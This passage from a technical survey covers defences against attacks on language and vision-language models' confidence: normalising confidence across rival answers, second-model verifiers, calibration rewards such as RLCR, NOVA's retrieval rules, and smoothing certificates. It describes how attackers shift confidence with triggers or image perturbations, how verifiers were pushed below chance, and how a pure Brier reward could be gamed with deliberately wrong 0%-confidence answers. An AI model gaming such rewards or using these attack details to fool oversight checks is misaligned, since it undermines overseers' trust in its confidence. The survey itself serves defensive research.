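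Part of the reason may be that the factor always lies between 0 and 1, so the method can only lower confidence. On sentence completion, Gemini's stated confidence had an ECE of 22.6 points, and the correction left it at 22.6 in all three styles. The model's token-probability results suggest it was right about 90% of the time on this task. If so, overconfidence could account for at most about 10 of those points, so the model was mainly underconfident and needed its confidence raised.

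Much of the improvement in token probability could come from lowering the confidence of overconfident models, which doesn't require hints. Temperature scaling also lowers confidence, and on Llama it gave almost the same average Brier score, 0.182 compared with 0.180. On Gemma-3-4B it left ECE at 32.4 points, which is surprising because a single temperature removed most of a larger Gemma 3 model's miscalibration on French text. The temperature used in the comparison may have been poorly fitted.

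Two more flexible corrections of the token probabilities performed nearly as well as the method in *CaliDist*. For Llama on paraphrase detection, they brought ECE to 3.7 and 4.3 points. *CaliDist* reports 2.5 for its own method in that comparison, but 7.0 for the same model, task and style in its main results.

AUROC is better evidence that the hints add information, because multiplying every confidence by the same factor would not change it. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose by 4 to 10 points on all four tasks tested. On Yahoo questions sorted by topic, it rose from 0.606 to 0.707.

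One hint per rejected option adds three calls for a question with four options and nine for a question with ten. The main results for the assertion style used two hints per option, which doubles the number of added calls. On scientific sentence inference, which has four options, Llama used about 5,600 tokens per question with one assertion per rejected option, including the original call. Measuring agreement across fifteen samples used about 17,100 tokens per question. ECE was 8.0 points with the hints and 28.1 with an entropy measure based on the samples.

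No test included an attacker, but the formula can't raise confidence. If an attack lowers confidence in a right answer from 90% to 55%, the corrected number can't exceed 55%, so the method can't prevent needless deferral. It might still catch wrong answers whose confidence an attacker has raised, if hints still change those answers. An adaptive attacker would look for an input that raises confidence in a wrong answer and also keeps hints from changing it.

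### Comparing confidence in rival answers

A model that knows little about a subject may assign high confidence to any plausible claim about it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of Kang Ji-hwan, a South Korean actor. A model might state 60% confidence that Kang was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% that Kang was born in 1990. Kang can't have been born in both years, so the two numbers should add up to at most 100%.

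Their method has the model generate rival answers, rate each one in a separate prompt, and divide its confidence in the original answer by the total. Let f(c) be the model's confidence in claim c, c<sub>0</sub> the original answer and C the set of rivals. The corrected confidence is

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c \in C} f(c)\,w_{\text{unique}}(c)\,w_{\text{contra}}(c)\right)}$$

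If two rivals express the same claim in different words, w<sub>unique</sub> gives each a weight of one half so that the claim isn't counted twice. The other weight, w<sub>contra</sub>, is close to zero for a rival that is compatible with the original answer, as a claim about Kang's birthplace would be. A separate language-inference model estimates both weights.

If the model gives 60% to each of the two years, the total is 1.2 and confidence in the answer 1980 falls to 50%. If it also gives 30% to 1985, the total is 1.5 and confidence falls to 40%. When the total is below 1, the formula does not change the original confidence, because the model may have failed to generate the answer to which it would assign the highest confidence.

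The method then averages this result with sampling agreement. If 30% of sampled answers name 1980, the final confidence in the last example is 35%. Combining the two makes sense because the answer a model is most likely to write can differ from the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B, these answers matched on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also checked whether excessive totals go with mistakes. They had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each trivia question. The mean and median totals were higher when the model's main answer was wrong, although many wrong answers had a total near zero. Totals often exceeded 1 for right answers too, perhaps because some of those answers were lucky guesses.

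The correction lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on SimpleQA (a harder set of factual questions) and 0.055 on claims in generated biographies, compared with the best existing method. With ten model calls, it gave better calibration than sampling agreement did with 100. It also spreads out scores that had bunched at the top. Without the correction, no threshold could accept a useful share of Qwen3-8B's right answers on TriviaQA without also accepting about 24% of the wrong ones.

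Normalising confidence across rival answers does not help when a model is consistently wrong about a question. The Llama model whose stated confidence was 100% for "convex" and 0% for "concave" would stay at 100% after normalisation, because the two figures already sum to 100%. Measuring agreement across samples might lower the final confidence, but only if the model sometimes gave a different answer.

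These experiments used ordinary questions, so we can only infer whether the correction protects against attacks. A trigger in the system prompt would probably affect the ratings of rival answers as well as the main one. If a model rates three competing answers at 90%, 60% and 50%, its corrected confidence in the first is 45% (90/200). If a trigger lowers every rating by a fifth, to 72%, 48% and 40%, the corrected confidence is still 45%. This protection ends when the ratings total less than 100%, and it doesn't apply to an attack that lowers only the main answer's rating. An adaptive attacker could also try to change which rivals the model generates.

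### Checking the answer with a second model

The defences so far take confidence from the same model that the attacker is manipulating. Khanmohammadi and colleagues first tried this approach too. They left their vision-language models unchanged and trained new classifiers on the models' internal states, penalising changes in confidence under attack. With a weak penalty, one classifier for Gemma had an AUROC of 0.865 on ordinary pictures and 0.061 under attack. The strongest protection they achieved there raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it to 0.629 on ordinary pictures. Before the experiment, they had set a target of at least 0.55 under attack with useful ranking on ordinary pictures. No classifier reached it, and the closest had 0.755 on ordinary pictures and 0.536 under attack.

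They then gave the picture, the question and the answer to a separately trained model and had it judge whether the answer was right. The table shows how well this verifier separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 12 pairs of answering model and verifier. In every attack the answering model's reply stayed the same.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | AUROC of the verifier |
|---|---|
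| No attack | 0.655 |
| None: the attack targets only the answering model | 0.571 |
| Sees only whether the verifier accepts an answer | 0.601 |
| Sees the verifier's score | 0.480 |
| Sees the verifier's weights | 0.287 |

An attacker with no access to the verifier still did it some damage, but far less than to the answering model's own readout, whose AUROC on the same pictures was about 0.05. An attacker who could see the verifier's scores pushed its AUROC slightly below chance. In the nine pairs where the attacker had white-box access and could calculate the effect of each change exactly, the verifier's AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.223, about as badly as the answering model's internal readouts did.

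The verifier did slightly better against an attacker who saw its decisions than against one with no access, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues treat the two results as indistinguishable. The difference doesn't mean that revealing decisions is safer, because the attack on the answering model already used knowledge of which answers were right, and the search based on decisions had a limited number of queries.

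The decision-based search reversed the verifier's verdict on about half of the items. The items it failed to reverse were mostly those on which the verifier had been most certain. In the pair with the strongest verifier, resistant items scored an average of 0.335 from the accept-or-reject boundary, compared with 0.047 for reversed items. The attack needed a median of 132 queries to first reverse a verdict from this verifier, compared with 52 to 63 for weaker ones. A more accurate verifier may therefore be harder to attack, at least while its weights stay secret.

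An operator who uses a second model should keep its scores private and avoid open models that an attacker could identify and download. Hiding the second model's decisions is harder, because a user may notice when a question goes to a human or takes longer to answer. The verifiers also performed worse than the answering models' typical readouts when nobody was attacking. On ordinary pictures, the verifiers' average AUROC was 0.655, compared with medians between 0.72 and 0.83 for the readouts.

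## Training models to keep confidence calibrated when inputs change

Developers who can change a model's weights, or train a new readout on its internal states, can train for accurate confidence directly instead of correcting each confidence score afterwards. However, this training works best on inputs similar to the training examples, and an altered input may be unlike any of them.

### Rewards that use the Brier score

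Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, software scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and stating full confidence in a wrong answer does not lower the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to this reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model states an answer and a confidence q. With z as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

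$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that its answer is right, p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 50% earns 0.45 and stating 100% earns 0.40. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

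If the reward were the Brier term alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas an answer with an honest 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. Under RLCR, the deliberately wrong answer earns 0 and the honest one earns 0.49 on average. Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty would bring the problem back, because it has no upper limit. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the deliberately wrong answer.

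The result concerns average reward over the training inputs, so it doesn't cover inputs that never occur in training and provides little assurance about rare ones. If one training question in 1,000 has a misspelling that makes confidence 70 points too high, correcting the overconfidence raises the average reward by only 0.0005. A model might also learn to state 90% confidence on short arithmetic problems because it solves 90% of them in training, and still state 90% when typos cut its accuracy to 60%.

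### RLCR on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both necessary paragraphs, a third had one and a third had neither, so the training data already included distractors and missing evidence. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

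| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, the model's expected calibration error was less than half of what ordinary training produced, but still seven times as large as on HotpotQA. The model's confidence in contradictory answers to the same question added up to about 100% on HotpotQA, but more than 100% on unfamiliar questions.

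The six other sets contain new questions, not altered copies of old ones, and the main experiments include no typos, paraphrases or attacks. The closest evidence on altered inputs is the good calibration on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, but the training data also had paragraphs missing.

Training may also fail to reach the best possible reward, because the model learns only from the numbers it happens to state. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses before such training. If π<sub>i</sub> is the probability of stating number i, η<sub>i</sub> the raw score behind it, u<sub>i</sub> its expected reward and J the average reward, then training changes the score in proportion to

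$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A number that the model states once in 1,000 samples therefore gets very little reinforcement, even if it is the right one.

When Wang and colleagues applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The two tests contain different problems, so the comparison does not directly measure the effect of altering inputs. But it gives little reason to expect the model's confidence to fall far enough when noise makes a problem harder.

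CalibSFT trains the model on examples with varied confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the success rate on that question and 100% if the response is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 60% of the responses are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. The training set has the same number of examples for each target, so low confidence values become common. This step improved calibration and ranking with five reinforcement learning methods on 16 sets of mathematics and reasoning questions.

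*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by measuring confidence as the relative probability of two reserved tokens. Training can adjust this probability directly, without the model first having to generate a particular number.

### Adding altered copies to the objective

Training can cover altered inputs if it includes an altered copy x′ of each input x. The simplest objective has two terms, averaged over the training questions:

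$$L = \left(c(x) - z\right)^2 + \gamma\,\left(c(x') - c(x)\right)^2$$

The Brier term makes confidence accurate, and the other term, with weight γ, penalises any difference in confidence between the original and the copy.

A model that always stated 50% would reduce the difference term to zero, just as a constant readout is perfectly robust to paraphrases. Only the Brier term discourages this, because it uses the correct answers. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent, but acknowledges that calibration, unlike its other examples, needs an external source of truth.

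The difference term also trains the model toward the wrong confidence when the alteration makes the question harder. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the original and 50% of the time on the altered copy. With a Brier term for each version and γ at 1, the objective is lowest at 77% confidence on the original, which is 13 points too low, and 63% on the copy, which is 13 points too high.

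It is better to compare the change in confidence with the change in the chance p of being right:

$$L_{\text{change}} = \left[\left(c(x') - c(x)\right) - \left(p(x') - p(x)\right)\right]^2$$

This turns the norm from the opening section into a training target. In the example, constant confidence now incurs a penalty of 0.16. The Brier term is still necessary because the new term would be zero if confidence were 20 points too high on both versions.

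In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models this way on multiple-choice questions about medical images. Each question had four versions, which paired either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or replacements. They estimated p from ten sampled answers per version. The objective also included a term that pulls confidence towards 50%, to prevent extreme values, and one that keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before training.

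The table shows averages over three benchmarks for MedGemma-4B, a Google model for medical text and images. The ConfTuner method trains with a Brier score but without altered copies.

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.549 |
| ConfTuner | 0.311 | 0.599 |
| Senoglu and colleagues | 0.155 | 0.693 |

The altered copies seem to help mainly with ranking answers by confidence. On the benchmark that supplied the training questions, removing the change term cut AUROC by 20.5% but improved ECE by 9.8%. For the other model, Qwen2-VL-7B, AUROC was only slightly higher than ConfTuner's (0.691 compared with 0.679). On the hardest benchmark, no method ranked answers better than chance with either model.

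For MedGemma, the pull towards 50% had four times the weight of the Brier term, so the two terms together favour only 58% confidence in an answer that is right 90% of the time. This may be why MedGemma's ECE on its training benchmark worsened from 0.146 to 0.184, although its AUROC improved from 0.628 to 0.926.

The main tests used ordinary questions with their images. They are good evidence that training on altered copies improves calibration in general, but they don't measure whether confidence falls by the right amount when the image is missing.

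### NOVA's rules for retrieved passages

Liu and colleagues, who found that counterfactual passages left models confident and wrong, also designed a training method for this problem. NOVA follows three rules:

- **Conflict**: if the passages contradict each other, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given without any passages.
- **Irrelevant text**: adding irrelevant passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
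- **No useful passage**: if no passage helps, the model should rely on its memory.

The training examples combined HotpotQA questions with passages, some of which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be false or unhelpful. The model being trained then wrote several responses to each question. In each response, it judged the passages individually and as a group, and gave an answer with a confidence number.

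Software discarded responses that misjudged the passages or didn't apply the relevant rule. For each question, it then kept the remaining response with the lowest Brier score, which favours high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. About 2,000 examples remained after the types of passage group were balanced, and the model learned to imitate them.

Liu and colleagues report that NOVA improved ECE by 10.9 percentage points in-domain and 8.0 points out-of-domain. "In-domain" means three passages per question, as in training, although only one of the four test sets was HotpotQA. "Out-of-domain" means five passages per question on two of the same sets, which is a modest change. A harder test used real passages that Contriever retrieved. The table gives average ECE over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

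| Method | Three passages | Five passages | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| NOVA | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Stating the rules in the prompt gave about half of the improvement with three passages. Training on the same answers and confidence numbers without the written judgements gave almost none, so the judgements seem to matter more than the numbers. An ECE of 0.30 with real retrieval is still high. The experiments did not include larger models or passages written by an attacker who knew the rules.

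The conflict rule is the most questionable of the three, because a model's memory may be out of date. Suppose a company has replaced its chief executive since the model was trained. A recent article names the new one and an old article names the predecessor. The passages conflict, so under the rule the model should name the predecessor with its original confidence, say 90%.

The dates of the articles should affect confidence more than this. If the recent article has a 90% chance of being right and the old one is ignored, Bayes' rule lowers confidence in the predecessor from 90% to 50%. If the model also recognised that its memory was old and started at 50%, its confidence in the predecessor should fall to 10%.

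Liu and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a model can't reliably tell which passage is true. That is reasonable when two undated passages of similar quality disagree about a stable fact. But the false passages in training were invented rather than outdated, so the model gets no practice at recognising that a fact has changed. The rule could also let an attacker make the model disregard a whole collection of sound passages by adding one false passage to it.

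### Readouts trained on disturbed or weakened models

A developer can also train a separate readout on the model's internal states without changing the model's answers. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) bases such a readout, CCPS, on the idea that the internal state behind a well-founded answer should be stable under perturbation.

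For each token of the answer, CCPS takes the model's last internal state H<sub>0</sub> and calculates the direction d in which the token's probability falls fastest. It then moves the state along this direction in five steps:

$$H_s = H_0 + \epsilon_s\,d, \qquad \epsilon_s = 4, 8, 12, 16, 20$$

The method calculates the new token probabilities at each step. A small classifier then predicts whether the answer is right, using measurements such as how far the state had to move before another token became the most likely, and how large the lead over the second most likely token was along the way.

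Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard set of multiple-choice questions, CCPS had an ECE of 4.2 to 4.6 points, compared with 16.6 to 49.7 for the two main competing methods. Its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.78. On open-ended questions, CCPS was still the best calibrated, but for the two smaller models, a method that fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

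CCPS disturbs the model's internal state, not its input, and the team did not test it on altered questions. Stability under internal disturbance can differ from stability under input changes. For example, if a typo makes the model read a different word, CCPS could measure a stable state behind a wrong answer. CCPS was also one of the readouts that failed under the later attack on vision-language models.

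Readouts of this kind must be trained on examples of mistakes, which are scarce if the training questions are easy. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) create mistakes by weakening a copy of the model. They use either dropout, which switches off random parts of the model's attention layers, or unlearning, which trains the copy to do worse on selected questions. The readout learns to predict right and wrong answers from the weakened copy's internal states. The developer then applies it to the original model, whose accuracy stays the same.

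The readouts were trained on 1,000 easy questions that the original models answered with over 90% accuracy, then tested on harder ones. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with dropout, where the readout uses the model's state after the answer. The last column gives the Brier score for always reporting a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on that test.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
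|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (very hard) | 24.7% | 0.551 → 0.179 | 0.685 → 0.624 | 0.494 → 0.227 | 0.186 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard) | 36.6% | 0.455 → 0.100 | 0.741 → 0.708 | 0.423 → 0.219 | 0.232 |
| ARC-Easy (easy) | 92.9% | 0.054 → 0.199 | 0.824 → 0.791 | 0.064 → 0.099 | 0.066 |

Dropout greatly reduced overconfidence on the hard questions but worsened calibration on the easy ones. Across all models and readouts, it improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 comparisons on hard questions, but AUROC fell in six. Most of the benefit therefore comes from lower confidence overall rather than better separation of right and wrong answers. On GPQA, no readout for any of the three models did as well as giving every answer the same constant confidence, although a developer would need hard questions to choose that constant.

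Hager and colleagues tested harder questions but did not test altered ones. A model reading damaged text may have internal states like those of a weakened model reading clean text. If so, the confidence readout would respond correctly to typos, but this appears to be untested.

### Training against the worst alteration

All the altered copies so far came from a fixed recipe or a random process. Adversarial training instead searches for the most harmful alteration of each input and trains on that one. If ℓ(x′) is the error in confidence on an altered copy, the two approaches choose the model's weights θ to minimise

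$$\text{random: } \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\ell(x')\right] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x'} \ell(x')\right]$$

Of the 1,000 misspellings in the opening section's example, only one changed confidence, by 70 points. The worst squared change is therefore 0.49, but the average is only 0.0005, so training on random misspellings has almost nothing to correct. With five random copies of each question, training would include the harmful misspelling for only one question in 200.

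*Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes penalising a model whenever small alterations to its input change its output more than its stated uncertainty would justify. This is a sensible aim, though a model that was always very uncertain would escape the penalty. The paper also derives an upper limit on the risk under the worst alteration, but the last step replaces the worst change in output with the average change, which can be far smaller. The limit therefore doesn't follow, and relying on it could give false security.

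The evidence on adversarial training comes from image classifiers. Ordinary adversarial training uses attacks designed to change the model's answer, and it doesn't reliably keep confidence calibrated under attack. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration error, in percentage points, before and after the most harmful of four attacks that left the answers unchanged.

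| Pictures | Training | No attack | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard | 3.7 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 20.7 | 25.6 |

Adversarial training greatly improved calibration under attack on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained classifier was less well calibrated without an attack than the standard classifier was under attack. An attack that raised the adversarially trained classifier's confidence reduced its calibration error to 11.9 points, which suggests that the training had made it underconfident.

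Two methods train models on attacks that target their confidence. Obadinma and colleagues generate images that raise or lower a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted class, and train the classifier only on these images. They conclude that their attacks remain highly effective against the defences they tried, including this one. Emde and colleagues train on attacks that maximise the Brier score or the calibration error, and report that this can improve the worst-case calibration they can prove.

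A brief literature search found no published attempt to train a language model's own weights against attacks on its confidence, though it may have missed one. The closest experiment, described in the previous section, trained new readouts for vision-language models while keeping the models' weights fixed, and none of the readouts met its target.

One obstacle to training on adversarial inputs is the computation needed to find them. Obadinma and Zhu's searches took about ten tries to lower stated confidence on a question, so attacking 20,000 training questions once would take about 200,000 extra model calls. The developer would have to repeat the search as training changed the weights, because old attacks might no longer be the worst ones.

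It is also unknown whether RLCR, CalibSFT or NOVA makes a model harder or easier to attack. RLCR and CalibSFT widen the range of confidence scores a model states, which could let an attacker shift them further. In the attacks on stated confidence, scores fell most under the prompting method that made them least overconfident. A test would have to aim the attack at the trained model and also report AUROC on clean questions, because a model that always stated the same number would resist every attack.

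## Proved limits on how far an attack can move confidence

A model that withstands every known attack on its confidence may still fail against a new one. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration of the input up to a given size, whether from a known attack or a new one, can push confidence outside a given interval, such as 78% to 96%. Emde and colleagues combine this with a second proof, that the answer can't change, to prove a limit on how much an attack can worsen calibration across a set of answers.

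### Averaging over noisy copies

Most certificates for large models use randomised smoothing, which averages the model's results over many noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) used this method to prove that a classifier's answer can't change, and *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to confidence.

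The average changes slowly because two similar pictures have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies. Let c̄(x) be the average confidence in an answer and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Let R be the largest distance the attacker may move the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to its colour values. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function, every altered picture x′ within that distance satisfies

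$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar c(x)) - \tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; \bar c(x') \;\le\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar c(x)) + \tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose average confidence is 90% and R is half of σ. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is 1.28, so the limits are Φ(0.78) and Φ(1.78), or 78% and 96%. If the attacker can move the picture twice as far, the limits widen to 61% and 99%.

These limits assume the worst possible model, which gives 100% confidence on one side of a boundary and 0% on the other. Real models are usually smoother. If every noisy copy gives exactly 55%, the average will stay at 55% under attack, but the formula guarantees only 35% when R is half of σ. Kumar and colleagues therefore derived a second bound from the whole distribution of scores across the copies, which gave much stronger guarantees in their tests.

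A developer can run only a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture to get a certificate that holds with 99.9% probability. The guarantee also applies only to the averaged model, as *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out, so the developer has to deploy that slower model instead of the original.

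### The worst-case Brier score

Once each answer has a confidence interval from l to u, the worst possible Brier score follows directly. A right answer contributes (1 − c)², which is largest when the attacker lowers confidence to l. A wrong answer contributes c², which is largest when the attacker raises confidence to u. The attacker can alter each input separately, so the worst total is the sum of the worst cases:

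$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right}} (1 - l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_i^2\right]$$

The table shows the limits for four answers, calculated using the smoothing formula with R at half of σ. Every lower limit is above 50%, so none of the answers can change.

| Answer | Confidence | Interval | Contribution without attack | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 78–96% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
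| Right | 80% | 63–91% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Right | 70% | 51–85% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | 80% | 63–91% | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Average | | | 0.20 | 0.31 |

No attack within the limit can raise the Brier score above 0.31. A real attack may not raise it that far, because the intervals can be wider than the range of confidence the attacker can reach.

### Why calibration error is harder to bound

The confidence values that maximise the Brier score don't always maximise ECE, because errors within a confidence band can cancel out in ECE. For example, suppose an attack can move the confidence of one right and one wrong answer anywhere from 62% to 78%, and both fall in a band from 60% to 80%. The Brier score is highest when the right answer is at 62% and the wrong one is at 78%. Average confidence is 70% and accuracy is 50%, so ECE is 0.20. Raising both to 78% increases ECE to 0.28, even though the right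 answer's confidence becomes more accurate.

ECE can also jump when an answer crosses into another band. If the right answer could fall slightly further, to 59%, it would leave the band and its error would no longer offset the wrong answer's. ECE would rise to (0.41 + 0.78)/2, or about 0.60. The attacker therefore has to choose both a band and a confidence for each answer. If 2,000 answers can each reach two bands, there are 2<sup>2000</sup> possible arrangements.

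Emde and colleagues wrote this search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and found an approximate solution within minutes. Their solver found calibration errors up to about 0.2 higher than an ordinary gradient search did. But an approximate search can miss the true maximum, so its result is only an estimate of the worst case, whereas the Brier bound is a proved limit.

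### Results on images

The experiments used the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At R = 0.25, the certified Brier score was about twice the normal score for models with little smoothing noise, and less than 50% above it for models with more noise. More noise gives narrower intervals but makes the classifier worse when there is little or no attack.

The table compares ordinary adversarial training with Emde and colleagues' training on attacks that maximise calibration error, introduced in the previous section. It shows the best CIFAR-10 results among models whose certified accuracy (the share of answers proved both right and unchangeable) is close to the highest.

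| R | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE (approximate) | Worst-case Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 → 0.101 | 0.087 → 0.088 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 → 0.272 | 0.109 → 0.107 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 → 0.422 | 0.289 → 0.209 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 → 0.471 | 0.363 → 0.249 |

Training on calibration attacks helped most at large values of R, where the guarantees are weakest. A Brier score of 0.249 is almost what a constant confidence of 50% would receive. On ImageNet, the improvement from this training was only 1% to 2%.

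Even the largest of these limits covers only small changes. An R of 1.0 covers a change of about 5 of 255 steps to every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture. The largest R certified for ImageNet was 3.0, which is about 2 steps per value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. The attack on vision-language models described earlier could change every value by up to 8 steps, so a certificate of this size would not cover it.

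Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, tried to avoid the computation that smoothing requires in medical image classifiers. They used the gradient to estimate how fast confidence changes around each picture, multiplied that rate by R, and added the calibration error of each band and an allowance for sampling error. For vision transformers, the resulting bounds held in 90% to 99% of bands when the test pictures resembled the calibration pictures. For ResNet-18, another type of classifier, the bounds held in only 23% to 57% of bands when the test pictures came from a different distribution.

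The method is better described as an estimate than as a certificate, because a proved bound would never fail when its assumptions hold. It fails partly because a gradient gives the slope at a single point, and confidence may change faster nearby. The allowance for sampling error also doesn't cover answers that the attack changes from right to wrong.

### Obstacles for language models

A literature search found no certificate for the confidence of a language model that writes free text. Certificates for text prove that a classification stays the same when an attacker changes a limited number of words. These include the certificates for large language models in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) and *CluCERT* (2025).

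The smoothing formula for images doesn't apply to text because edits to text are discrete. Early certificates for text relied on calculating the range of a model's internal values over all permitted word substitutions. According to *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022), this approach doesn't work for models such as BERT that split words into pieces. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead smooths over random synonym substitutions. This covers every combination of synonyms without checking each one. A 20-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has about 95 trillion versions.

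Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, create noisy copies by deleting words at random, which also covers attackers who insert or delete words. Suppose the method deletes each word with a probability of 90%. A word that the attacker has replaced then survives in only 10% of the copies, and the other 90% look just as they would without the attack. One replaced word can therefore change the share of copies that vote for an answer by at most 10 percentage points. For r replaced words, the largest change is

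$$1 - 0.9^{\,r}$$

which is 19 points for two words and 41 for five. The same reasoning would bound an average of confidence scores, because each affected copy can change its score by at most 1. Huang and colleagues tested only whether the answer could change.

The experiments used RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on five sets of news articles, film reviews and emails. The median text had a certificate against two to eight edits, depending on the set. The sets' average text lengths ranged from 38 to 385 words, and the longest texts had the strongest certificates. A long article still has a recognisable subject when most of its words are missing, but a short question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" does not, because deleting 80% of it leaves about one word.

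Paraphrases are a separate problem because they can replace most of a sentence's words and keep its meaning. A certificate would need a precise limit on changes in meaning, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models give different estimates of how close two texts are in meaning, especially in specialised fields. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) certifies stability only over a finite list of edits declared in advance, so an attacker can use a paraphrase that isn't on the list.

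Long answers make voting difficult. A model can easily choose the same letter for many noisy copies of a multiple-choice question with four options, but it will rarely write the same 100-word explanation for different copies. The developer could group explanations by meaning, but the certificate would then depend on how accurate the grouping is.

Smoothing also needs many model calls, even when all the copies agree. If 100 out of 100 copies agree, we can be 99.5% certain only that the true agreement rate is at least about 94.8%, because at that rate all 100 would agree about 0.5% of the time. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) used 100 altered copies per example but required proof of a 99% rate at the same level of certainty. No example could have passed, because that proof takes at least 528 copies.

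Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation needed by accepting a weaker guarantee. They run the full certificate on a few hundred inputs and use the results to set a threshold for a check that needs much less computation, based on the model's score on one noisy copy of the input. In their main image tests, this cut the number of model runs per input from 2,000 to 51. On average, the check is guaranteed to wrongly approve an answer changed by an attack for at most 5% of inputs, but no particular input is guaranteed protection.

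The next table shows the share of news articles that each method certified with a RoBERTa classifier. The full certificate covers any kind of edit, while the check that needs less computation covers only inserted words.

| Edits | Full certificate | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

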